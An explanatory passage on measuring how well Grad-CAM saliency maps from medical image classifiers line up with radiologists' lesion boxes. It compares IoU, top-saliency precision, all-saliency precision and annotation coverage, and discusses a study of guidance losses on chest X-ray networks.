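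A low IoU is therefore hard to interpret. *Browser-Based Multi-Cancer Classification Framework Using Depthwise Separable Convolutions for Precision Diagnostics* (2025) reports an average IoU of 0.08 between Grad-CAM maps and lesion outlines, and describes this as "partial but clinically relevant" localization. The IoU alone cannot support that description, because a small, well-placed map and a map that is far too large could both score 0.08.

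### Three scores for loosely drawn boxes

Some medical researchers now measure placement and completeness separately. In *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) used chest X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes around abnormal areas. These boxes can contain a lot of healthy tissue, so requiring a map to fill them would favour diffuse maps. The researchers therefore used three scores that don't require this.

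| Score | Definition | Effect of stronger guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Top-saliency precision | share of the highest-valued half of the pixels that lies in the boxes | fell |
| All-saliency precision | share of the map's total mass that lies in the boxes | rose |
| Annotation coverage | share of boxes in which at least 1% of the pixels belong to the highest-valued half | fell |

All-saliency precision is explanation precision calculated after min-max scaling. Annotation coverage counts boxes rather than area. If an X-ray shows two lesions and a map marks a small spot on only one, explanation precision can be 1 while annotation coverage is 0.5. Missing one lesion lowers the coverage, but marking only a small part of the other does not. The 1% threshold is low because the disease may fill only a small part of the box.

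Faruqui and Dubey trained 224 networks, covering seven diseases, eight training losses and four strengths of guidance. The guidance was an added loss that penalized Grad-CAM values outside the boxes, with a weight of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. They present the three scores as plots, which show clear trends. As the weight rose, median accuracy stayed about the same, but mean accuracy fell slightly and results varied more between networks. Without guidance, the maps spread over much of the X-ray, which gave high annotation coverage but low precision.

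Faruqui and Dubey interpret the changes as a trade-off. Weak guidance leaves broad maps that touch more of the boxes, while strong guidance gives concentrated maps that miss some boxes but put less mass outside them. This explains the fall in annotation coverage well. The fall in top-saliency precision is more puzzling, because the published formula for the added loss is 1 minus that score.

The size of the selection may be part of the answer. The score always selects half of the X-ray, so if the boxes fill 20% of it, even a perfect map scores only 0.40. Suppose that, with the same boxes, a map has 92% of its mass on a spot that lies inside a box and fills 5% of the picture, and the rest is spread faintly over 45% of the picture outside the boxes. Its all-saliency precision is 0.92, but its top-saliency precision is 0.10, below the 0.20 expected of a random map. With a selection this large,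 top-saliency precision is a poor measure of whether a map's brightest spots fall inside the boxes. Selecting the top 1% or 5% would measure this better.

The training procedure may explain the rest. A network cannot learn from a map in which every pixel is either on or off, because small changes to the network leave the map unchanged. The program may therefore have kept the graded values of the selected pixels. In that case, the loss would have rewarded moving saliency mass into the boxes, which raises all-saliency precision, rather than moving more of the selected pixels there.

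Guidance losses based on the difference between the network's raw scores for "disease" and "no disease" gave higher precision than those based on probabilities. Losses based on the raw score for "disease" alone gave poor results on all three measures. Accuracy differed little between most of these losses, so it would not have been enough to identify the networks that produced well-placed maps.

All three measures compare maps with boxes, which may not reflect what a radiologist needs. A radiologist screening for any sign of disease may prefer a map that touches every lesion, even if it includes some false marks, while a radiologist checking why the network diagnosed a particular disease may prefer a more concentrated map. A reading study could give radiologists maps from weakly and strongly guided networks and record missed lesions, false alarms and reading time.
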